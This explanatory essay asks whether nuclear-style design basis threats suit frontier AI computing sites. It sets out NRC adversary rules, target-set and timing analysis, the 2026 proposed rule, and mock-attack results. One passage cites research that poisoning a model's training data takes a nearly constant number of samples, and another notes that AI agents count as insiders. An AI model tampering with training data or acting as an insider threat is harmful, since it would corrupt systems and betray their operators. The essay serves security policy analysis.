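# A design basis threat for frontier AI computing facilities

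## What a design basis threat is and what it would protect at an AI computing site

A design basis threat (DBT) is an official description of the attackers that a protected site must be able to defeat. It covers their number, skills, weapons, computer tools and tactics, and whether an insider helps them. The idea comes from nuclear security. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has had DBTs in its regulations since 1979. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) added the concept to its recommendations to governments in 1999, according to its *Development, Use and Maintenance of Threat Assessment and Design Basis Threat* (2016).

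A DBT might also suit the largest AI computing clusters, which hold things that foreign intelligence services would like to steal and machinery that they might like to break. Whether it does depends first on how a DBT works and what these sites could lose.

### From threat assessment to tested site

The phrase "design basis" comes from engineering. The designer of a sea wall chooses a flood height that the wall must withstand. Engineers call that load the design basis, and a higher flood, though still possible, is "beyond design basis". The builder is responsible for protecting against floods up to the chosen height, while evacuation plans and the state deal with higher ones. A design basis threat (DBT) divides responsibility for attacks in the same way, but because attackers look for weak points in the defences, a threat description goes out of date faster than a flood height.

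The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a 2021 guide for governments, describes the DBT as one step in a process that starts with a threat assessment. Intelligence services, police, the military and the regulator pool what they know, discard what is not credible, and describe who might attack and with what, including the attackers' motives, numbers, explosives, money, persistence, computer skills and willingness to die. The assessment itself places no obligations on operators.

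Officials then derive the DBT from the threat assessment. They drop adversaries who could not cause unacceptable harm and, with caution, those who have no wish to. They sort the rest into types, adjust for policy and tailor the result to the site. They may not drop an attacker because existing security measures would stop him, since the operator could later remove measures that the DBT no longer justified. They also may not combine the worst traits of every known group unless a single real adversary could have them all. In the policy adjustment, caution about incomplete intelligence raises the attacker's assumed capability, while cost-benefit arguments can lower it. A DBT is therefore a policy decision that draws on intelligence, and the attacker it describes can be much less capable than those the intelligence services fear.

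The regulator gives the DBT to the operators, who use it to develop attack scenarios for their own sites. These scenarios include the attackers' likely route, how long each barrier would hold, and how likely each sensor is to detect them. The operators design defenses against the scenarios and submit a security plan, which the regulator judges against the same DBT. American reactor operators also face mock attacks. The IAEA suggests that governments might review the DBT every 12 to 18 months.

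The IAEA's guide includes a blank model form for a design basis threat, with one column for armed attackers and one for unarmed attackers. Officials fill in the number of people, whether funding is low or high, whether the attackers use stealth or force, the type and quantity of explosives, and whether an insider is passive (giving information) or active (taking part). For computer attacks, they record whether the attackers write their own software tools, can influence the supply chain, and can keep coming back. Governments treat the completed form as sensitive.

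Every DBT also divides responsibility between the operator and the state. The operator must defeat threats within the DBT, while the state has the main duty to counter threats beyond it, with the operator's help.

A government could instead list required measures, such as a double fence or two-person access to a vault, and inspect for them. This is easier for everyone, and the IAEA considers it suitable for lower-consequence sites, but an operator could install everything on the list and still fail to stop a competent attacker. The government could also set an acceptable level of risk, but it would then have to estimate how likely an attack is, and for a foreign intelligence service that would be close to guesswork. A rule that specifies an attacker avoids this estimate by assuming the attack will happen, but it requires more skill from both the regulator and the operator.

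### Inside a frontier compute facility

A frontier compute facility is a data center, or a linked group of them, large enough to train or run the most capable AI models. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side into four zones.

The computing zone holds the accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic. Fast links join the chips within a rack, and a second network joins the racks, so that they work as one machine. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts frontier clusters at hundreds of thousands of chips. The storage zone keeps training data, finished models and checkpoints, which are saved states of a half-trained model. Requests and outside data enter through the access zone, and answers leave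 through it. Administrators use the management zone to schedule jobs, install software and watch the logs. From there they can also reach a small service processor on each server's board. This processor runs independently of the operating system and can change the firmware, so an intruder who takes control of it operates below the level of most security software.

The computers at an AI site depend on the industrial plant around them. Large AI sites often draw electricity on the scale of gigawatts, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), and they need transformers, backup generators and heavy cooling to use it. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, its power and its cooling to a separate NIST effort, so their draft covers only part of what an attacker could target.

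Employees, contractors and administrators all have access to an AI computing site, and Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as insiders, a category nuclear planners never needed. Many sites also have tenants, customers who rent computing power and may share the same chips. Users want their data kept private, model owners want their models kept safe from everyone else, and the operator wants protection from the code tenants run. The duty to protect a reactor falls on its licensee, the company that holds the license and must meet its conditions, but at an AI site it could fall on the developer, the building's operator or both. The site's boundary is also uncertain, since Microsoft has connected distant data centers with dedicated fiber so that they can train one model together.

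### The losses to prevent

The loss that analysts discuss most is theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. RAND, a US research organization, warned in 2024 that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them", because the developer's restrictions on use no longer apply. Frontier weights take hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, according to IAPS, but a thief can use them easily. Their size helps the defender, because they run to terabytes and nobody can memorize them or read them out over the telephone.

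*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes algorithmic know-how as spread over code, documents, messages and researchers' heads, and able to leak through a conversation or a visible screen. This know-how is worth stealing because better algorithms save computing power. The paper reports that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, they halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain each year. Much of this knowledge is kept in offices and on laptops far from the cluster, so a DBT for the computing site would protect only the share held at the site.

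Tampering with a model or a training run is harder to picture because the building stays intact and the machines keep running. An attacker might corrupt the training data, alter a checkpoint or change the weights directly. Poisoning may take little effort even when the training set is large. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research in which the number of poisoned samples needed stayed nearly constant regardless of the training set's size. Guo and Tomlinson point to experiments in which memory attacks on graphics processors badly degraded a model's accuracy. They also note that defective chips sometimes produce wrong results without warning, so an operator who finds a strange error could mistake sabotage for a hardware fault.

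On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data center facilities in the Middle East. According to Brookings, the strikes caused structural damage, interrupted power and led to further damage from fire-suppression water. Disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can also take a large cluster offline without damaging any chips. How long it stays offline depends on spare parts, and TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* relays a warning that China, which makes many of these components, could delay the replacements. Operators already prepare for short interruptions by saving checkpoints so that a run can resume, since hardware at this scale fails daily, sometimes hourly. A DBT would therefore have to specify how long an outage must last before it counts as the harm to be prevented.

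The last loss is unauthorized use of the computing power, by an intruder or by a customer using a false identity. The US government already treats customers' identity as a security matter. A Commerce Department rule of November 16, 2026 requires suppliers to get a license before shipping advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule is a trade control, however, and guards more against paying customers than intruders.

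The NRC's DBTs guard against radiological sabotage and against theft or diversion of nuclear material. At an AI computing site, stealing model weights or know-how corresponds to theft, unauthorized use is closest to diversion, and tampering and destruction resemble sabotage. The sabotage comparison is loose because nuclear planners worry about a release of radiation, not about lost electricity sales, and an AI cluster that is knocked offline releases nothing hazardous. The case for treating its outage as a public harm rests on what depends on the cluster. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that federal agencies, the military and infrastructure operators are now embedding AI so deeply that an outage could cause failures elsewhere. If that is not true of a particular cluster, its outage is mostly a commercial problem for its owner.

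Theft of model weights differs from theft of nuclear material in two ways that matter more for design. First, a thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it can with nuclear material. Second, the IAEA considers a cyberattack alone very unlikely to be enough to remove nuclear material, but one may well be enough to steal weights from an AI site.

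Police may recover stolen uranium before anyone uses it, but a stolen model file that has reached a foreign server can be copied again within minutes. The model loses some value as newer ones appear, but the defender still has to stop the theft before the copying finishes. Because the files are large, limiting the speed of outgoing traffic delays the thief while somebody responds, as a thick vault wall would. One terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second and about three months at one megabit per second. Guo and Tomlinson mention limits of this kind for high-security sites.

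### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026, no country was publicly known to have a DBT for AI clusters or to require operators to hold a security license to run one. The evidence that neither exists is fairly direct for the United States. It is weaker for other countries because it rests on the lack of any published sign, and a government could keep a DBT secret.

The United States lacks even a settled voluntary standard. Guo and Tomlinson wrote in July 2026 that AI data center security lacked established standards, guidelines and best practices of its own. Their draft is a first step, and private companies are free to ignore it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that ordinary data center standards remain useful but do not define weights, checkpoints or training runs as assets to protect. Operators either treat an AI cluster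 like any other data center or improvise their own security measures.

Federal policy has focused more on AI models than on the buildings that house them. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary government access to new frontier models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing or permitting of them. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require reviews before release, but it is still a bill. The reviews would cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, but not whether an intruder could steal it.

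Illinois has come closer. Starting January 1, 2027, a state law will require large developers to safeguard model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access, according to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. The law covers two of the five losses, and part of a third if the intruder runs the stolen model on the owner's chips.

According to New America, a Washington think tank, China's 2016 Cybersecurity Law requires data centers to protect themselves against domestic and foreign threats. The law applies to data centers in general. RAND's researchers have sorted attackers into five classes of ability. This is the closest thing to a public draft of an AI threat description, but the classes are not binding because RAND is a research organization. RAND's work on how to enforce AI security includes a government-run standards regime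 only as an illustrative model. On November 30, 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) were still urging Washington, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, to stop treating the security of AI labs as a private business decision.

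## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission names the adversary

The United States has written down who the attacker is for its nuclear plants, which no government has publicly done for AI clusters. The public part of the description takes up about a page of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1, *Purpose and scope*). That page does not give the number of attackers or the size of their bomb.

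### Two threats and the sites that face them

The section contains both of the NRC's DBTs, for radiological sabotage and for theft or diversion. The theft DBT applies only to a "formula quantity" of material that could go into a nuclear weapon. The name comes from the sum the NRC uses to decide how much is enough:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium) ≥ 5,000

Only uranium enriched to at least 20 percent counts. Five kilograms of uranium-235 reach the threshold, and so do two kilograms of plutonium.

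Power reactors face the sabotage DBT. Category I fuel cycle facilities, which are licensed to handle formula quantities of strategic special nuclear material, generally face both the sabotage and theft DBTs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that gave 10 CFR 73.1 its present wording. Lower-risk sites have a reduced DBT or none. Research and test reactors are exempt, and a reactor owner that stores spent fuel under a general license need not plan for a bomb delivered by boat.

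The two descriptions match almost word for word. They differ in the loss to be prevented, which matters for the design because a saboteur is finished after destroying the equipment, while a thief still has to get out.

### The attacker, element by element

The attackers may storm the site, enter by stealth or use deception, including diversions to draw the guards away. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumes they can attack in any of four ways: as one group through one entry point, as several groups through several entry points, as a mixture of groups and lone attackers, or as individuals entering at different points. The operator must defend against all four. The Commission observed that splitting up does not always favor the attackers, and in mock attacks the adversary team can study the site's plan and concentrate its force if that works better.

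The attackers are dedicated people with military training, "willing to kill or be killed", who know enough to find critical equipment or locations. Guards therefore cannot expect them to retreat after taking casualties, and a confusing floor plan offers little protection.

The NRC's design basis threat includes insiders in two places. The first covers an insider who helps an outside force, either passively or actively. Active help can mean opening doors, disabling alarms and communications, or joining the violence. The second reads only "An internal threat", so an operator must also plan for an employee who acts without any outside assault. The NRC does not count police or National Guard soldiers stationed at a plant as insiders, because they do not work for the licensee and the agency has no authority over them. It would treat an attacker who had infiltrated a responding police force as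 an external adversary. An AI site would have many more people to classify as insiders or outsiders, including tenants and visiting technicians.

The attackers carry silenced automatic weapons that are accurate at long range. They also bring explosives for breaking in or destroying the reactor or parts of the security system, and incapacitating agents, which is why the NRC requires armed responders to have gas masks. Land vehicles and boats can bring them close to the plant's vital areas, which house the equipment that prevents a radioactive release.

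The DBT also includes land and waterborne vehicle bombs, and attackers may use either as part of a ground assault. A defense that can handle a truck bomb or an armed team alone could still fail against both if the blast lets the team in.

The last element reads, in full, "A cyber attack." The regulation is detailed enough about armed attackers to mention silencers, but it doesn't describe a hacker's skills, tools or purpose. Cyber attack would probably be the most important element for an AI cluster, and this wording would give a designer almost no guidance.

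### What the public may not know

The NRC supplements the public text with adversary characteristics documents, which give operators details such as particular weapons and ammunition. These documents contain either classified information or Safeguards Information, which is unclassified security detail that the law protects. Only people with clearance and a need to know may read them. Companies may currently keep Safeguards Information only on computers cut off from outside networks, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) has proposed relaxing this restriction.

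The protected details include the number of attackers and the size of the vehicle bomb. The NRC says only that it believes the figures are appropriate. It withholds them for operational security, because an attacker who knew how many people the plants prepare for could bring more.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has described how it chose the number of attackers. Its staff compared group sizes across hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, kept the few very large attacks in the data, and checked for changes in the long-term trend. They also studied terrorists' training manuals and the few known attacks on protected facilities. Law enforcement, intelligence and homeland security agencies took part.

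The size of an attacking group depends on what counts as one attack, so statistics could not settle how many attackers a plant should prepare for. Nineteen men carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001, and several members of the public told the NRC that plants should prepare for a comparable number. The agency disagreed, pointing out that the US government's terrorism report for 2001 described four separate but coordinated hijackings, though the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. The largest group was five men by the first count and nineteen by the second.

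The arrangement also lets the NRC change the assumed attacker without changing the regulation. It can update the adversary characteristics documents after its periodic threat reviews as long as the new details fit the regulation's public wording, which now gives no number of attackers. The agency can therefore respond quickly when intelligence points to a greater threat. It can also weaken the assumed attacker without the public finding out.

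### How events changed the description

Before the 2007 rule, the regulation described the attacking force only as "several persons" or a "small group". Outside critics have written that in the 1990s this meant three attackers helped by one passive insider.

The NRC next added a land vehicle bomb to the DBT in 1994, after two incidents the year before. In February 1993 an intruder drove a station wagon through a gate at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and into the turbine building. Less than three weeks later a truck bomb exploded under the World Trade Center in New York. Lyman (2026) recalls in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that vehicle bombs and ground assaults by heavily armed groups were the main worries before 2001. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticized the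 agency.

After September 11, the NRC reviewed its assumptions, and on April 29, 2003, it issued orders that strengthened the design basis threats (DBTs). Plants had to add guards, patrols and barriers, check vehicles farther from the buildings, and screen employees more thoroughly. Lyman writes that the NRC also increased the assumed size of the attacking force, and that plants were somewhat better prepared for a ground assault for a few years afterward.

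Congress then told the agency to revise the regulation itself. The Energy Policy Act of August 2005 listed twelve factors that it had to consider:

1. the events of September 11
2. physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats
3. attacks by several coordinated teams with many members
4. help from several employees
5. suicide attacks
6. threats from water and air
7. large explosives and other modern weapons
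8. attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the plant
9. fires, especially long ones
10. attacks by large coordinated teams on shipments of spent fuel
11. the adequacy of plans to protect the public after an attack
12. theft or diversion of nuclear material

The act required the NRC only to consider these factors. The agency included several in the final rule and left out others, most controversially an attack from the air. It published the rule on March 19, 2007, after receiving 919 comments.

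| Element | Before the 2007 rule | Since the 2007 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the force | "Several persons" or "small group" | No size given; four modes of attack |
| Willingness to die | Assumed but not written | Written into the text |
| Inside help | One individual | Number left open |
| Weapons | "Up to and including" those listed | "Including" those listed |
| Transport | Four-wheel-drive land vehicles | Any land vehicle, and boats |
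| Vehicle bomb | Four-wheel-drive land vehicle | Any land vehicle or boat, possibly combined with an assault |
| Cyber attack | Not mentioned | "A cyber attack" |

The words "up to and" in the old weapons clause limited the weapons that operators had to expect. Removing them lets the NRC specify heavier weapons in the protected documents.

The proposed rule of November 2005 did not explicitly list cyber attack. After one commenter asked for an independent assessment of the plants' computer vulnerabilities, the NRC agreed that the threat belonged in the DBT and added it.

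The NRC issued the orders nearly twenty months after the September 11 attacks and the final regulation five and a half years after them. The orders avoided most of that delay, but the NRC could issue them only because it already licensed the plants. A government without licensing power over AI clusters would lack that faster route.

### From a named attacker to a design

The NRC leaves each licensee to design its own defense against the DBT, and the analysis starts with target sets. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause the harm the defense is meant to prevent. For today's reactors, that harm is significant damage to the reactor core or sabotage of spent fuel.

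Suppose that either of two pumps can cool the core alone and that one switchboard powers both. Attackers can stop the cooling by destroying both pumps or the switchboard, so the target sets are {pump A, pump B} and {switchboard}. The attackers win if they destroy everything in any one set, so the guards must keep at least one item in every set intact. If they hold the switchboard and pump A, the reactor is safe even if pump B is destroyed. A real plant has many more sets, but the operator can use the same logic to decide where guards and barriers are most useful.

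The analyst may not assume that the guards will succeed. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed text, the analyst may count an action by plant staff, such as starting a backup pump, only if there is enough time, the attackers cannot interfere, and the equipment, procedures and training are in place. Operators must also consider cyberattacks when they identify target sets, since an intruder in the network might disable a pump without physically reaching it.

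Next comes timing. Sensors detect the attackers, barriers delay them, and guards respond. Only delay after the alarm helps, because guards who do not know about an attack stay where they are. The figures below are invented, for a path that takes the attackers 300 seconds:

| Stage | Seconds to pass | Seconds left afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 20 | 280 |
| Open ground | 30 | 250 |
| Outer door | 90 | 160 |
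| Corridor | 40 | 120 |
| Inner door and last target | 120 | 0 |

The guards need 240 seconds to reach their positions. If the alarm sounds when the attackers start to breach the fence, the barriers will delay them for another 300 seconds, and the guards arrive with 60 seconds to spare. If it sounds only after the attackers have broken through the outer door, 160 seconds of delay remain and the guards arrive 80 seconds too late, even though the barriers are the same. The operator needs an alarm within the first minute, so the useful sensors are those at the fence and on the open ground.

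Sensors sometimes miss people. If each of those two has a 70 percent chance of detecting the attackers, and the two fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. Allowing a little for a slow response gives about 0.9. This is the probability of interruption, the chance that guards arrive in time to confront the attackers. The probability of neutralization is the chance that they then stop them. The standard formula in physical security multiplies the two:

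probability of effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization

If the guards win eight out of ten such fights, the defense stops 72 percent of attacks of this kind (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). Perfect sensors would raise that to 80 percent, and guards who won nine fights out of ten would raise it to 81 percent, so this operator has slightly more to gain from better guards.

Both probabilities depend on the attacker the government has named. If the DBT includes explosives that cut the last stage from 120 seconds to 30, the whole path takes 210 seconds, and the guards arrive too late even if the alarm sounds at the fence. Adding attackers would not change the timing but would make the fight harder to win. A revision to the protected documents can therefore make an adequate plant inadequate without any change at the site. The formula also assumes that an attack occurs, so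 0.72 does not measure how likely one is.

The NRC's rules contain no comparable calculation for computers. A separate regulation, 10 CFR 73.54, has required cybersecurity programs at operating reactors since 2009. Operators must identify the digital systems used for safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with any supporting systems whose compromise would harm those functions. They must protect these systems against attacks that would expose or corrupt data, block access or disrupt operation. They must also plan how to detect an attack, limit the damage and restore the affected systems.

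The agency considers this regulation performance-based because it sets the outcome and lets operators choose the means. In practice, operators can follow approved guidance that lists security controls. On the public evidence, cyber regulation relies much more on these listed controls than on a described attacker, although the protected documents may contain a fuller description. The regulation's results are also hard to judge. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that no licensee has ever filed a notification under its dedicated rule for cyber events, because plants have used the older channels for safety and security incidents instead.

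### The proposed rule of June 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to cut unnecessary burdens in reactor security. On June 23, 2026 the agency proposed a rule, "Modernizing Security Requirements", that would keep the DBT as the standard. A plant's physical protection program would still have to protect against the sabotage threat in 10 CFR 73.1, and the agency mentions no change to the attackers' attributes in its explanation of the physical security changes. The rule would change the harm that operators must prevent and let some sites stop planning for the attacker.

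A plant must currently prevent significant core damage. The proposed objective is to prevent a release of radioactive material that would exceed the reference doses the NRC already uses to judge reactor sites and designs. The usual figure is 25 rem to a person at the edge of the site over two hours. If attackers melted the core but the containment building held the radiation in, the defense would have met the proposed objective.

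About half the core melted in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, yet the NRC has estimated that nobody at the site boundary could have received more than 0.1 rem. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that guards would no longer have to prevent an attack that released more radioactive material than that accident did. The proposed dose limit is 250 times the Three Mile Island estimate, which supports the objection.

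The NRC answers that it needs an objective that fits every design because some new reactors have no conventional core to damage. It adds that existing reactors would comply by continuing to prevent core damage. They could keep their present programs, but could also choose the looser options.

The proposal also introduces "achievable target sets". A target set is achievable if the DBT attackers could destroy it, staff could not repair or offset the loss in time, and the result would be an irreversible release above the limit. A plant that has no achievable target sets, even without relying on guards, alarms or operator action, would be exempt from the rest of the main physical protection rule, but other requirements, such as cybersecurity, would still apply. A plant that has none only because of such active measures would have to ensure that they would work against the DBT. Any other plant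 would need the full program.

Until now the DBT has determined how strong a reactor's defenses must be. Under this scheme it would also help determine whether a reactor needs armed defenses. Describing a weaker attacker in the protected documents could therefore exempt a site, and the public could not check the reasoning. Some spent fuel stores outside an operating reactor's protected area could stop planning for the DBT without any such analysis.

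Plants would no longer have to keep at least ten armed responders. They could rely partly on police or other offsite forces, or entirely on them if the Commission approved in advance. The Union of Concerned Scientists doubts that local police have the training and resources to stop a terrorist attack and warns that other calls could delay them. To make up for a 20-minute police response, the plant in the timing example would need 1,200 seconds of delay after the alarm instead of 240. A new reactor deep underground might provide that much delay, but an existing plant would probably find it difficult.

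The NRC estimates that the rule would save a net $561 million over 30 years at a 7 percent discount rate, or $1.01 billion at 3 percent, with nearly all of the savings going to industry. Annualized, this is $45 million to $52 million, or somewhat under $1 million for each of the country's fifty-odd nuclear plants, and it includes changes to drug testing and other matters unrelated to guards. Union of Concerned Scientists staff say the rule is clearly meant to let owners cut spending on security. The estimate suggests that saving money matters, but the savings are too small to imply that most plants would dismiss their guards.

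In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), Chairman Ho Nieh says that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies and that the proposed ones would remove unnecessary burdens "without compromising security". The proposal's preference for results over prescribed measures is consistent with the idea of a DBT. If a camera detects intruders better than a floodlit strip of ground, the operator should be free to use it. But a regulator that prescribes fewer measures depends more on testing, and the proposal would also reduce the number of drills and the guards' participation in mock attacks.

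One part of the proposal would instead tighten protection against theft of certain fuels that are more highly enriched than ordinary reactor fuel and that many new reactor designs require. The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomes this change.

Comments closed on July 27, 2026. The rule was still pending on October 22, when the NRC completed a separate rule on reusing government test data in license applications. The agency called the separate rule its first major change to reactor regulations since the president's order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. News coverage through late November showed no final security rule.

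## How mock attacks test nuclear plants

A security plan depends partly on guesses about people, such as how quickly the guards will move and whether they will notice a second group of attackers. Every three years the NRC tests those guesses with a mock attack on each plant. In these force-on-force inspections, a team with the abilities described in the DBT uses laser guns and pretend explosives to try to reach and "destroy" a complete target set, while the plant's guards try to stop it.

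### Four weeks at one plant

According to a 2026 NRC staff paper on the program, the inspectors prepare in their offices and then spend a planning week at the plant. They take briefings and walk the site to learn how many defenders it has, where they stand and how they plan to fight. Then they run tabletop drills, playing out attacks on a mock-up of the plant and discussing what police and emergency officials would do.

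The inspectors use the drills, the plant's procedures and past inspection reports to look for weak points, and write attack scenarios that target those points. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, the inspectors get technical help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's commando units.

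The inspectors give the scenarios to the mock adversary force, which plays the attackers and writes a detailed plan for each attack. The inspectors approve the plans and pass them on to the plant, then stay off site for two weeks. During that time the mock attackers rehearse, while the plant prepares schedules for the controllers who referee the exercise and works out how to simulate anything that can't be done safely. The plant may also object that a scenario is unrealistic, too vague or beyond the DBT. From 2027 this period will last three weeks, a change the NRC made after outside feedback.

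During the exercise week, the plant has two guard forces on duty. One fights the mock attackers while the other, the normal shift, keeps protecting the plant. The weapons fire blanks and laser beams instead of bullets. The NRC supplies this equipment through an agreement with the Department of Energy, which developed the standard for testing and calibrating it. In 2025, each inspection was meant to include two mock attacks.

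After each mock attack, the plant critiques its own performance, and the inspectors judge both the performance and the critique. If they find a serious weakness, the plant may have to take temporary measures, such as posting an extra guard, while it works on a permanent fix.

### Outcomes and the 2025 results

The inspectors gave each exercise one of four grades. The table shows how many exercises received each grade in 2024 and 2025. The 2024 figures come from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for that year.

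| Outcome | Meaning | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved strategy and protected the target set | 34 | 30 |
| Marginal | The guards saved part of the target set, but the attackers "destroyed" the rest before the guards stopped them | 0 | 1 |
| Ineffective | The strategy failed and the attackers "destroyed" the whole target set | 0 | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something abnormal skewed the exercise too much for a verdict | 4 | 0 |

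If the target set is a pair of cooling pumps, the exercise counts as marginal when the attackers destroy only one before the guards stop them, and ineffective when they destroy both. An exercise can be indeterminate even when the guards win. If they win with a tactic that is not in the plant's strategy or that conflicts with their training, the inspectors learn little about whether the strategy works.

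The NRC carried out 18 of these inspections in 2025, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel facility. They were supposed to include 36 exercises, but bad weather canceled two and a lapse in government funding canceled another. Of the 33 that took place, 91 percent were effective.

The NRC counted only eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, with zero to two each year. It rated all eight Green, the least serious of its four colors, which means "very low" security significance. A plant whose guards failed to stop mock attackers from simulating damage to the reactor core therefore received the same color as one with a minor paperwork fault.

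Most of the security problems that inspectors found at nuclear power plants in 2025 were in computers, which these mock attacks do not test. Of 61 findings, 41 came from 26 cybersecurity inspections and five from 18 force-on-force inspections. Nearly all the findings were minor, and the NRC expects the cybersecurity total to fall because it began regular cybersecurity inspections only in 2022. Still, a plant could defeat every mock attack and have serious faults in its network. That gap would matter more at an AI cluster, where the main worry is theft over the network.

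Findings of all kinds, including those at fuel facilities, fell from 123 in 2024 to 64 in 2025. The NRC attributes the drop to fewer problems in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, and to its own move toward risk-focused inspections. It also carried out fewer inspections (162, down from 180), and in June 2025 it told inspectors to check only the minimum number of samples unless a plant performed badly. The drop may therefore reflect less checking as well as any improvement at the plants.

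### The record since 1991

According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC has run mock attacks at power plants since 1991, and at first it visited each plant about once every eight years. In the early program, called the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation, the NRC provided the attackers and chose the scenarios, with help from Special Forces contractors.

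By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and at 27 of them (47 percent) the guards failed to stop the attackers from simulating a meltdown, according to Lyman. He had earlier put the failure rate at nearly half in a 2010 article for Nuclear Engineering International, citing an August 1998 memo by David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests. The guards faced only three attackers, and plant managers had months of warning, which many used to strengthen their security. On several occasions the attackers got inside the containment building, where sabotage would have made a large release of radiation almost certain.

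The NRC could do little about these failures because the tests were not a regulatory requirement, and failing one was not a violation. It ended the program in the summer of 1998. Orrik's memo was a formal dissent from that decision. After he and his colleagues took their concerns to the press, the NRC restored the tests but began planning a replacement.

The plant owners and their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, proposed to run the exercises themselves while the NRC watched. Orrik called this a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman writes that the NRC was about to accept the proposal when the attacks of September 11, 2001 made it politically impossible. Lyman campaigned on the other side of this dispute, so his account of the NRC's intentions is not neutral.

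The NRC suspended the exercises after September 11 while it reviewed its security rules, and started a redesigned program in November 2004. In 2005 Congress wrote the mock attacks into law. The NRC must evaluate security at the sites it selects at least once every three years, using force-on-force exercises that simulate the DBT "to the maximum extent practicable". It must also reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the result, though the commissioners decide which steps are "necessary and appropriate".

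The plants then did much better. In 2008 guards failed to protect target sets twice in 24 inspections. That is a rate of 8 percent if the failures were at different plants, even though the NRC had by then strengthened the assumed attacker. New training standards and the power to treat a failure as a violation probably helped. Lyman agrees that security has improved greatly since the 1990s, but estimates that five to ten percent of plants still fail each year. On average, the NRC's figures roughly fit that estimate, although it recorded no ineffective exercises in 2020 or 2024.

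The NRC's staff paper makes a good case for continuing to test plants that usually defeat the mock attackers. The exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors cannot easily see in written plans, even at plants that have been through several rounds. For example, after watching guards move and choose targets, inspectors suggested ways to avoid shooting colleagues. But the NRC has been running fewer mock attacks of its own. It went from three per inspection to two in 2014, when it also began observing one run by the plant, and then to one in January 2026.

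### Criticisms of the exercises

Plants know in advance when a mock attack is coming, as they would not with a real one. Lyman objected in 2010 that plant managers knew the dates of the 1990s tests months ahead, and inspectors today still visit about two weeks before the mock attack. The plant also receives the attack plan, so a fair test depends on the plant's planners not telling the guards. Under the NRC's procedure, plants get this information for practical reasons. Referees need to know what should happen and when, and the plant has to prepare safe simulations and have enough guards for two forces.

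Some advance notice is therefore hard to avoid, but it means the NRC tests guards when they expect an attack. Lyman noted that the exercises do not measure fatigue, which became a serious problem when guards worked as many as six 12-hour shifts a week after September 11. In 2007 a television station obtained footage of guards asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC addressed fatigue separately, through rules that took effect in 2008 and generally limited guards on 12-hour shifts to 48 hours a week, with exceptions for outages and emergencies.

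Critics also object to who supplies the attackers. Earlier complaints concerned a contractor that also sold guard services to the plants. Now the Nuclear Energy Institute manages one mock adversary force, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage another. A team employed by the industry might not try its hardest to expose a plant's weaknesses. The NRC replies that inspectors and Special Operations advisers oversee the teams to check their readiness and address conflicts of interest. According to its public description of the program, the NRC also controls the design of the inspections. Control over the scenario is probably the more important safeguard, because even a motivated attacker cannot expose a weakness that the scenario avoids.

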